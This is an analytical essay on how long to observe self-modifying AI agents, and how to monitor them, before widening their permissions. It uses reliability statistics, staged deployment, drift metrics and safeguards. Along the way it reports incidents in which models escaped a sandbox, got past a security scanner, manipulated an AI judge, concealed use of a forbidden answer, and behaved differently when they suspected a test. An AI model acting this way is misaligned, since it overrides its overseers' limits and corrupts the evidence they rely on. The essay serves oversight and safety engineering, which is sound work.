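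Using the formula also requires an estimate of s, the share of faults that the monitor catches. One method is to plant known faults and count how many it catches. If it catches 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for s runs from about 27% to 73%, and at 27% the bound is about 1 in 2,500. Planted faults also cover only the kinds that somebody thought of. A monitor that catches half of every kind of fault is much better than one that catches all permission errors and no data leaks, because a clean report from the second gives no bound on leaks. The formula also fails for a system that behaves differently when watched.

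### Related tasks

The 28,000 repairs may not be independent either. They might come in groups of 100 that share a codebase or a set of instructions, so that if one repair in a group goes wrong, the others are more likely to. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 28,000 repairs are then worth about 2,570 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1 in 860. Making up the difference would take 153 days.

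This correction is only a rough guide when faults are rare, because the correlation between unseen faults is hard to estimate. A more cautious maker could treat each group as a single test. It would then have 280 clean tests and could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 93 groups contain any serious fault. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that work with office files and tools, takes a similar precaution. It derives many test cases from 76 source tasks and calculates its margins of error by resampling whole source tasks, so related cases stay together.

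Related faults are likely. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Copies of one agent also share weights and a scaffold, so they should fail together even more often. Running 100 copies therefore adds many repairs but proportionally less new evidence.

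A record with no failures can be less reassuring than one with a few isolated failures. In its analysis of driverless cars, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor's confidence in a safety bound can approach certainty after some failures. This may be because a clean record could come from many near-copies of one easy test, while scattered failures show that the tests differ.

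### Changed conditions

A single bound for all repairs can also hide a small but dangerous group of them. *CUBICS* (2026) describes assessments of driverless cars that let failure rates vary with environmental conditions instead of assuming one rate for all driving. For the billing agent, suppose that only 2% of repairs involve payment data. The 14-day period then includes just 560 payment repairs, so the bound for them is 1 in 187. If a new customer needed only payment repairs, the overall bound of 1 in 9,300 would be badly misleading.

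Enabling self-modification is a bigger change than adding a customer. The bound applies only to the frozen version, and observing that version for longer cannot extend the bound to an agent that writes to its own skill library.

Evidence from before a change may still count for something if there is a good argument that the change has not made the system less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that applies evidence from before a change to a driverless car to the changed car, assuming the change was an improvement. The old evidence can add little. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a driverless car moves to new conditions, where 9% of scenarios are hazardous instead of 14%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new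 conditions alone, confidence in the car is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to about 0.899, and more old evidence would barely increase it.

That car was moving to an easier environment. The maker of a self-modifying agent usually has no comparable reason to think that a new permission makes the agent safer, so the count restarts. The old count still provides a baseline for comparison and some assurance that the agent did not enter the new stage with a common fault.

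A history of harmless changes gives only limited assurance that the next one will be harmless. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times out of n. If an observer starts with no view about how reliable the method is, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten self-modifications without trouble, this gives 11/12, or about 92%, and only if the eleventh change resembles the first ten.

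### What other industries learned from operating experience

Engineers who work on aircraft, nuclear plants and driverless cars have argued for decades about how much a record of safe operation can prove. Much of the argument concerns what Littlewood and Strigini call "ultra-high" dependability, such as the aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Their approach is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a prior belief about how often the system fails and updates that belief as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins with complete ignorance, they find that the probability of surviving a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

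t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so 14 clean days would give the billing agent only an even chance of another 14 clean days. It would have a 95% chance of completing about 1,500 more repairs without a fault, which is less than a day's work. This result sounds harsher than the rule of three, but it measures something different, the chance of no faults at all in future use, averaged over every fault rate that remains possible.

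An observer with stronger prior beliefs can claim higher reliability, but the claim then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want a system whose median time to failure is a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. They end up confident that it meets the target only if they essentially believed that before testing.

Finding and fixing faults as they appear still requires long observation. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to appear early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new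 and possibly worse fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time. For the same reason, the billing agent's count should restart after its engineers fix a serious fault.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for one failure is over a million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They concluded that statistical testing could not establish reliability at this level.

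Cars present a similar difficulty. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation reported in 2016 that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. This figure follows from the rule of three, and Strigini (2021) equates it to 100 cars driving continuously for 12.5 years.

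Observation is still useful for AI agents despite these results, because few agents need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A two-month observation period can establish a bound of 1 in 40,000, which may be enough for an agent whose mistakes people can reverse. Short periods are also good at ruling out bad versions. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which an assessor is 90% confident that the chance of a mishap per mission is 1 in 10 million, but allows a 10% chance that it is really 1 in 100. The overall chance of a mishap per mission is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. By Bayes' rule, 500 clean missions would lower it to about 7 in a million, because a system with a 1 in 100 chance of a mishap per mission would almost certainly have had one by then.

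Regulators have handled the remaining uncertainty in different ways. Western civil aviation authorities require evidence of good engineering practice rather than statistical proof that software is safe. The British nuclear regulator asks for evidence of sound production and for independent checks that include statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software, while recognising how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. The nuclear approach seems the better model for self-modifying agents, whose makers can't rely on good engineering practice alone because there is so little experience of what good practice is.

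### Extending use in steps

A developer can start using a system before proving that it is safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to aircraft. Flight tests might provide a thousand flights, while an aircraft type may eventually make a hundred million or more. But at first the authorities only need confidence in the few aircraft that will fly during, say, the next six months. If those flights go well, they support confidence in a larger fleet for the following six months.

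Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, which they first circulated in 2021, turned this into a method for deciding how fast to expand. It starts from a prior probability P that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap. Suppose it has completed T tasks without a mishap and is about to do F more. If the system does have faults, nobody knows its fault rate q, so the method assumes the least favourable one. This is a rate low enough for the fault to have stayed hidden so far, yet high enough for it to appear soon. The probability of F more tasks without a mishap is then at least the lowest value, over all q, of

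[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵀ⁺ᶠ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵀ]

The result depends on P and the ratio of F to T. Bishop and colleagues call the largest F that meets the required confidence the "confidence horizon". If the billing agent's maker wanted 95% confidence of no serious faults, the horizon would be the longest future period for which 14 clean days give that confidence.

| Prior confidence that the version has no serious faults | Further repairs covered | Time at 2,000 repairs a day |
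|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,120 | about half a day |
| 50% | 5,600 | about 3 days |
| 82% | 28,000 | 14 days |
| 92% | 140,000 | 70 days |
| 95% | 2.8 million | 1,400 days |

The strong result in the last row largely reflects the maker's 95% confidence before observing anything. In the middle rows, a clean record adds useful confidence. With a prior of 82%, the agent can safely double its total exposure, and if the next 28,000 repairs also go well, it can double the total again.

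The maker could use this to expand in fortnightly stages. It would keep daily use the same for the second fortnight and double it in each fortnight after that. Ten fortnights without a serious fault would bring the total to about 14 million repairs. Each expansion would carry at most about a 5% chance of a serious fault, but the chance of one at some point during the ten fortnights could be higher, up to the 18% doubt the maker began with.

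Faster growth uses up the horizon sooner. If the maker adds customers at a constant rate from the start, total exposure grows with the square of time. A horizon of k times past exposure then lasts only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the period already observed. For k = 5, this is 1.45, so 14 clean days cover about 20 more days instead of 70. Bishop and colleagues also simulated a fleet of five driverless vehicles working in a controlled environment such as a mine. Two years without a mishap would have covered the next ten years if the fleet had stayed the same size, but only the next ten months if ten vehicles joined each month. Adding only three a month for the first year would have extended this to about 15 months.

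Whether this method applies to an AI agent depends mostly on the prior. Bishop and colleagues think substantial confidence that a system has no faults is plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for complex ones that rely on machine learning. Their weaker condition requires only that the fault rate be low enough to make no practical difference over the period considered. A rate of 1 in 100 million would be low enough for 140,000 repairs, since it implies 0.0014 expected faults. Even this weaker condition seems too much to assume of a whole coding agent, given the incidents that followed Mythos Preview's 24-hour review. It is more plausible for a small, well-tested component outside the model, such as the software that refuses database access without a valid credential. The method might therefore justify expanding an agent's use to the extent that such a component limits the harm,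 but it would provide much less evidence about mistakes the component cannot block.

The method also requires that the system and the way people use it stay the same, which is a good reason to freeze a version of a self-modifying system while counting its tasks. It assumes a perfect record too, so a single mishap destroys all the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when even one mishap would be alarming. It becomes too strict later, because a system with an acceptable but non-zero fault rate will eventually have a mishap.

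### Fixed periods, fixed exposure and stopping rules

A fixed observation period is the easiest rule to announce and the easiest for outsiders to check. A developer cannot rush it, and if it is long enough, it includes weekends, month ends and other calendar events. But it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of evidence, because a developer could satisfy it with an agent that sat idle. Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that others have proposed imply no bound on the fault rate unless we know how much the system did in that time.

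Requiring a fixed amount of exposure gives the developer the bound it wants, but it makes the waiting time unpredictable and creates a temptation to fill the quota with easy tasks. The developer can reduce that temptation by setting a separate quota for each kind of task, including the risky ones.

A fixed-exposure test that allows no faults will usually reject an agent that is worse than the limit of 1 in 9,300, but it will also reject many good ones. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 93,000, ten times better than the limit, would still fail the 28,000-repair test about 26% of the time. In a similar example from Butler and Finelli, a test that ends at the first failure and rejects only 5% of good systems will accept a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. Continuing to three failures reduces that chance to about 2% but makes the test much longer.

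A sequential stopping rule lets the length of the observation period depend on the results. Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. The maker chooses an acceptable fault rate, an unacceptable one and a tolerable chance of error in each direction, then updates its comparison of the two rates after every repair. If the rates are 1 fault in 93,000 repairs and 1 in 9,300, and the chance of error is about 5% each way, the agent passes after 30,500 repairs without a fault. Each fault adds another 23,900 repairs. The agent fails if it has two faults within the first 17,200 repairs, or three within the first 41,100. A good agent with no faults would take a day longer to pass than under the fixed rule, but one with a fault every thousand repairs would probably fail the test within a day or two.

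Under this rule, the maker may check the results as often as it likes, because Wald's limits account for repeated checks, which the ordinary 95% bound does not. Suppose the engineers check the ordinary bound continually and pass the agent as soon as the bound drops to 1 in 9,300. They would pass it on day 14 with no faults, on day 22 with one, on day 29 with two or on day 36 with three. An agent whose true fault rate is exactly 1 in 9,300 has a 5% chance of passing on day 14 and about an 11% chance of passing by day 36. If the engineers kept checking indefinitely, it would almost certainly pass eventually.

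Restarting the count can do even more damage. Suppose the engineers respond to each serious fault with a repair that doesn't work, then start a new 14-day count. An agent at the 1-in-9,300 limit would get through any one count only 5% of the time, yet on average it would produce a clean 14-day run within 89 days. The engineers would then truthfully report two weeks without a serious fault but leave out the failed attempts. Anyone who relies on a clean period should ask how many earlier periods ended in a fault and what evidence there is that the repairs worked. An error budget for the whole series of attempts, like the one Lu proposes for repeated gates, would limit this problem.

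Sequential rules suit minor faults better than serious ones, because the maker can tolerate a few minor faults and mainly wants to know their rate. If the agent gives itself access to a customer database, the engineers should stop and investigate, even if the limits would allow two more such incidents.

The billing agent's maker could combine these rules. It might require at least 31 days of observation, to include a month end, and at least 3,000 clean repairs involving payment data, which would bring the bound for that work to 1 in 1,000. Any serious fault would end the count, and a sequential rule would apply to minor ones. At 40 payment repairs a day, the 3,000 would take 75 days. To finish sooner, the maker could block the agent from payment data and finish observing the rest of its work after 31 days.

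## What to watch during the observation period, and what it can miss

A clean run of 3,000 payment repairs is good evidence only if the engineers would have noticed a fault and agreed that it was one. Before the period starts, they should decide what to record and which events will stop the count. Otherwise they will be tempted to explain away an awkward event, especially one on day 29 of 31.

The log should record all the agent's actions in order, including those a permission check refused, along with the agent's version and permissions at the time. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

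### Signals and thresholds

If an event ends the observation period, the engineers take the agent out of use, fix the fault and start a new count with the changed version. If an event extends the period, they keep the same version running and collect more evidence. The thresholds below are possible values for the billing agent at its 2,000 repairs a day, and another agent would need different numbers.

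| Signal | What to record | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Actions outside the assigned task | Files, machines and accounts that the agent touches without needing them for the repair | Any change outside the billing code ends the period; unneeded reads in more than 1 in 1,000 repairs extend it by 14 days |
| Attempts to gain permissions | Refused requests, searches for credentials, helper programs started with wider access | One success ends the period; if blocked attempts double within a week, it continues until the engineers know why |
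| Tampering with tests or logs | Edited tests, altered scoring code, gaps in the log | One confirmed case ends the period |
| Drift from a fixed baseline | Results on the same 500 reference repairs every week | A fall of five percentage points on any safety check extends the period |
| Near misses | Harmful actions that failed by luck or because the last safeguard held | One that could have exposed customer data ends the period; two lesser ones extend it by 14 days |
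| Human overrides | Each time a person stops, rejects or reverses the agent's work, and why | Overrides in more than 2% of repairs in any week extend the period |

If the first attempt to gain permissions ended the observation period, even when the attempt was blocked, the agent might never complete it. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored from Mythos Preview and its earlier versions. If a repair took 50 responses, the billing agent would produce 1.4 million responses in 14 days, and a rate just under 0.01% would mean about 140 attempts. The engineers still need to record blocked attempts, because they show what the agent would do if the block failed.

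Minor faults are also useful because they are common enough to measure. The clearest theme in feedback from Anthropic's staff on the final Mythos Preview was that it kept trying when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic thinks this resembles a milder form of the reckless behaviour behind the serious incidents. If the billing agent started making unneeded reads more often, the engineers would have a reason to look for signs of something worse before it happened.

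Tampering gets the strictest threshold because it casts doubt on all the other evidence. An earlier version of Mythos Preview tried to manipulate an AI judge that kept rejecting its code. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such cases and thought the attempts unlikely to fool most models. Even so, if an observation period had relied on that judge, the developer would have had to replace it and redo the count.

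Even a frozen version is worth checking for drift. Apart from chance variation, its results on the reference repairs should stay the same from week to week. If they get worse, either something the engineers meant to freeze has changed, or the software around the agent has. Either change would weaken the evidence collected so far.

Human overrides are the hardest signal to interpret. A falling override rate could mean that the agent suits its users better, or that they have stopped checking its work. The engineers can find out which by planting some faulty repairs, as they would to test a monitor.

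### Measuring drift with SAHOO

Comparing versions of a self-modifying system requires some measure of how far its behaviour has moved. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index (GDI), which compares a system's current answers with those of its first version, so that small changes add up:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional

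Semantic drift is a change in the meaning of the answers. To measure it, a model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and the distance between the lists shows how much the meaning has changed. Lexical drift is a change in how often each word appears, and structural drift is a change in features such as length, line count and the use of lists or code blocks. Distributional drift is the difference between a batch of recent answers and a batch of early ones, which can reveal a gradual shift that no single answer would.

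Sahoo and colleagues had people label sample answers as drifted or not, then chose the weights that best separated the two groups. The alarm threshold of 0.44 gave the best balance between false alarms and missed drift. For example, an answer might score 0.3 for semantic drift, 0.4 for lexical, 0.6 for structural and 0.3 for distributional. Its GDI would be 0.114 + 0.048 + 0.126 + 0.087 = 0.375, so it would raise no alarm.

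The experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 63 tasks in each of three areas. In each cycle, the model answered, and the system scored the answer and checked it against a list of rules. The system then put the problems it found into the prompt for the next attempt. A run could last up to 20 cycles, but it was meant to stop early if the score had barely changed for three cycles, if the GDI passed its threshold, if the answer broke every rule, or if the next answer seemed likely, based on the scores, to be much worse than the best so far.

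| Tasks | Quality score, first to last | Mean GDI | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 to 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations in the truthfulness tasks were fabrications, and most of the rest were overconfident claims. A program can check rules about code more easily than a rule against making things up, so people would need to read more of an agent's output during the observation period if it writes reports than if it writes code.

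These results are weak evidence about self-modification. The model's weights never changed, and what it learned on one task apparently did not carry over to the next, so the experiment resembles an agent correcting its own answer, which needs no pause. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the experiment without the safeguards, so nobody knows how much the model would have drifted without them. The average GDI stayed below 0.44, but the standard deviation was 0.12. If the values were roughly normally distributed, about one in five would have exceeded the threshold.

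The paper is also inconsistent about how the runs ended. It reports that scores levelled off on 27.5% of tasks in one place and 91.5% in another. It also reports 3,780 cycles in total, which is exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although many runs should have stopped early.

A more basic problem is that the index measures change, whether good or bad. A clearer, longer answer would raise it, while a repair with one extra line giving the agent access to the customer database might barely move it. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot reveal a fault already present in the first version, and that a system designed to evade it might succeed. For the billing agent, a rising index would be a good reason to read some repairs, but the engineers should check permissions even when it is low.

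Sahoo and colleagues recommend that people review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles, keep a saved copy from each cycle, and have a separate way to halt the process. They did not test this schedule against any other. In the 16 tasks they say never settled, drift crossed the threshold after 4.5 cycles on average, so a review at cycle 10 would usually have come after the first alarm. For high-stakes uses, they say a person could check the system between cycles. They also suggest stopping after five to seven cycles, since most of the improvement came early.

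In staged deployment, the interval of 10 to 20 cycles makes most sense for small changes made under a permission the system already has. For instance, once the billing agent can add skills to its library through an automatic gate, an engineer might read the log after every ten new entries.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The GDI compares answers, but an agent can also do harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

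In one internal evaluation, the model looked for faster ways to train a small language model, a task taken from a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and six later record-setting entries cited it, so a rollback could not undo the method's spread.

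In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem. The solutions were private, but the model tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it found a way around the scanner. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was trying to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests, which suited models that worked for shorter periods, had missed this persistence. Previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, and those that tried the same contest gave up on the public submission. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, so a model could obey a rule during a short test and lose track of it hours into a longer session.

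OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user then decides whether the alarm was false and the session can resume. This is quick, but a user who wants the result may not judge the alarm impartially.

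To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The case is good evidence that monitored use can reveal faults that tests miss, since OpenAI found them before it widened access. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI did not give the number of sessions or the share of unwanted actions caught, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. Success on known incidents is also weak evidence that the repairs would work on new kinds of incident.

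One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. In another, the model logged in to other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some of other employees' machines. Under the billing agent's thresholds, the timed-out command would count as a near miss and the logins as actions outside the assigned task. Together they would probably extend the observation period.

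### OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026

OpenAI widened its monitoring after an agent under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that earlier monitoring had focused on internal deployment and the most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Some other runs in which models used tools had no such monitoring.

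OpenAI's new rules cover all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. For the stronger Astra, they cover every use with tools. OpenAI added that requirement after deciding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to study the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within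 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, because a team that had to prove a violation first could spend days doing so while the model kept working. But if the two 30-minute targets run one after the other, an hour could pass between the first concern and the pause, and the harmful action may have happened before the concern arose. The billing agent would complete about 83 repairs in that hour. That might be tolerable if the engineers could reverse them all, but an agent that can delete records or send payments needs controls that block an action before it happens.

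OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which would add about $20 to every $100 spent running them. The figure varies with the kind of work. This is a modest expense for observing one agent for a month, but across a whole company it is large enough that managers will want to cut it once a version has gone a while without apparent problems.

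OpenAI officials acknowledged open questions about monitoring a model's written reasoning, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The report also mentioned early research showing that a model may leave its plans to break rules out of that reasoning. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI employees had struggled to keep up with the amount of data from the company's tests. METR later tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents by attacking it, and Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the result as "More work left to do" in *AI #192*.

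Monitors can also share the faults of the models they watch. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for relying largely on evaluators from the same family as the model under test, since their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A developer who uses one model to monitor another should therefore have people read a random sample of the sessions the monitor did not flag.

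### Why a quiet period can mislead

Some faults appear only after a trigger that may not occur during the observation period. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or software bug blocked its work. A fortnight in which every service ran smoothly would have given it few reasons to try. The bound on the fault rate from that fortnight would be a poor guide to its behavior on a day when the billing company's main database went down.

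Narrow use has a similar effect. A small pilot of Mythos Preview with outside partners produced no reports of serious alignment incidents, while wide use inside Anthropic produced a few dozen. The partners may have used the model too little, or for too few kinds of work, to encounter any. The billing agent's maker would have the same problem if its 40 customers all ran similar software.

Other faults are harmless until the agent gains a new permission. For example, a writable memory is harmless until the agent has internet access. A log of blocked and proposed actions gives some warning of such faults, as it did with the billing agent's unsafe skills, but an agent may never propose an action it has no reason to think possible.

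*Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the model's system card, makes the related argument that if each generation of models is more capable than the last, risk can keep rising while nothing bad happens. The absence of a disaster is therefore only modest evidence that the risk is low.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. It is "verbalized" if the model mentions it in its reasoning or answer, but it may show only in the model's internal activity.

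Anthropic looked for both kinds in Mythos Preview. It used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language, then checked the translations for signs that the model thought it was being tested. It found evidence that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

The rate was much lower when counted by turn (one response in a conversation). About 7.6% of turns showed awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 83% showed none. The difference seems to arise because one suspicious turn is enough for a whole conversation to count. In ordinary coding sessions inside Anthropic, only seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed awareness, and the model never mentioned it.

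The contrast is a good argument for observation periods, because if a model rarely suspects a test during real work, its behaviour there should be a better guide to what it will do later. However, the tests involved more dramatic situations than the coding sessions. Suspicion of being tested was particularly common when the model was threatened with shutdown, had great autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or could discover wrongdoing. Anthropic warns that higher stakes in real work might also make the model suspect a test more often.

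Anthropic had not applied this method to earlier models, so the 29% has no baseline. More recent evidence suggests that open mentions of testing are becoming more common. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports more of them in that model than in Mythos, although one set of tests found the opposite. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described verbalized awareness as "significantly higher than in prior models". These comparisons cover only what models mention, so they cannot show whether private suspicion has risen or fallen from 29%.

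A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. Mythos Preview's safety scores were not obviously different in the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion. In a more direct experiment, Anthropic weakened the internal patterns associated with test awareness in an early version of the model and repeated the tests. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly through more cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. The model still misbehaved less often than Anthropic's two previous models did without the intervention.

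So the ordinary tests probably made that version look somewhat safer than it was. The effect could be larger or smaller in another model, so developers would have to measure it each time.

### Getting more from the observation

Developers can make the observed work more varied and realistic. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. The billing agent's engineers could schedule an outage or let a credential expire on a copy of the system that cannot harm customers. They could also give the agent conflicting instructions, as in the contest where OpenAI's model made a mistake. Like planted faults, these exercises cover only what somebody has thought of, so they should supplement ordinary work.

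Examining a model's internal states can help when its words are ambiguous. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview came across an answer it was not supposed to see, used it, and disguised having done so. Internal patterns associated with avoiding suspicion were active at the time. Engineers can use this kind of evidence to distinguish concealment from an honest mistake when deciding whether an event should end the observation period.

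These methods are still immature. Anthropic tried a second way of detecting awareness of testing and found it noisy and only weakly correlated with the first. Companies that rent a model over the internet usually cannot see its internal activity, so the billing agent's maker would have to rely on the lab that supplied the model to use these methods.

Continuing to monitor after the observation period ends is the best protection against rare faults, because continued use gives them more chances to appear. Anthropic's monitoring found that both early and final versions of Mythos Preview had occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, apparently just to share it with colleagues. This happened in fewer than two in a million responses, and Anthropic then added controls to prevent it.

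Monitoring after the observation period helps only if the engineers still act on what it finds. They should keep the same thresholds, someone on call to pause the agent, and the previous version ready to restore. They will also want to reduce false alarms, as OpenAI did after the cautious first version of its monitor interrupted too much work. Each time they adjust the monitor, they should test it again with planted faults, because fewer alarms may only mean it has become less sensitive.

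## Adding safeguards and deciding whether to go on

Suppose that on day 20 the billing agent gives itself access to a customer database. The engineers take the agent out of use, and the day count ends. Before they reconsider giving it a writable skill library, they have to make the fault harder to repeat. Then they have to decide whether the agent should go any further, based on evidence that someone outside the team would accept.

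### Narrowing what the agent can reach

A lock-down should cover the faults the engineers saw and those that the next permission would make worse. Most of the work falls into six steps.

| Step | Fault it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer privileges: remove credentials the task does not need | The agent uses access that nobody meant it to use | Misuse of access that the task does need |
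| Isolated environment: cut routes to the internet, other systems and other agents | A mistake or break-in spreads | Flaws in the services that the agent can still reach |
| Protected weights and logs: block copying of the weights and overwriting of the logs | Someone steals the model, or the agent hides its tracks | Actions that never enter the log |
| Evaluator out of reach: keep the tests and their evidence where the agent cannot write | The agent passes by changing the test | An evaluator that is simply wrong |
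| Separate approval: one process proposes a change and another enables it | A faulty agent approves its own changes | An approver with the same blind spots, or in a hurry |
| Tested rollback: restore the earlier version in a drill | A bad version keeps running while engineers work out how to remove it | Whatever the agent has already done elsewhere |

Removing privileges is usually the easiest safeguard to add, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have. In August 2026 OpenAI reported reducing "standing privileges" in its research systems, meaning access that stays on whether or not a task needs it. The billing engineers could replace the agent's permanent database login with one that opens a single table and expires when the repair ends. If they remove too many privileges, the agent may look for workarounds, as Mythos Preview did, unless it has an approved way to stop and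 ask for more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Isolation limits the damage when an agent misbehaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now puts its sandboxes inside virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Extra layers help most when they fail independently. If two layers each let through 10% of escape attempts and fail independently, 1% of attempts get through both. If half the attempts that beat the first layer also beat the second, perhaps because both rely on the same software, 5% get through.

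OpenAI recommends write-once storage for logs, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This prevents an agent from deleting evidence of its actions and an engineer from accidentally altering the record, but it doesn't help with actions that were never logged. Protecting the model's weights guards against theft, which matters because a developer can't observe or roll back a stolen copy.

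The evidence the evaluator reads also needs protection, because test logs can be faked, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine project. Even without tampering, an evaluator can go out of date, because its makers designed it around the faults of an older version. A check for new database permissions would catch the billing agent's original workaround but miss a later one that borrows another program's permissions. The engineers should therefore plant faults in each new version's work and measure again how well the evaluator catches them.

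OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders used in training. A grader that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning could teach the model to leave its real plans out of that reasoning, and the developer would lose one of its best ways to monitor the model.

The approval process should run under an account that the agent cannot use, because otherwise the agent could approve its own proposals. Engineers should also test what the agent does after a refusal. OpenAI built such a test around auto-review, a system that can block an agent's actions. Each run began just after a refusal, and the model failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a poor configuration to get past the review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra never tried to get around the review.

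### What a rollback cannot restore

Engineers should rehearse a rollback because a version includes much more than weights. If they restore the model and its prompts but not its memory, the old agent may follow notes that the new one wrote. They also have to restore the skills, permissions and scheduled jobs, and make sure the old version can read the current data. Restoring old software may undo later security patches, so the engineers have to reapply them and rerun the gates.

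Even a perfect restoration changes only the developer's own systems. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model chiefly responsible. This kept the model from doing more harm but could not take back the private data that agents had copied, including some they had put in a public dataset. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Each may have to search its own systems and replace its passwords, whatever version OpenAI is running.

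The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more work it takes to clean up. If the billing agent starts writing wrong amounts on invoices and the engineers notice six hours later, the agent will have completed about 500 repairs. The engineers might restore the old version in a minute, but checking 500 repairs at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours, and some customers will have paid the wrong amount before the checks are finished.

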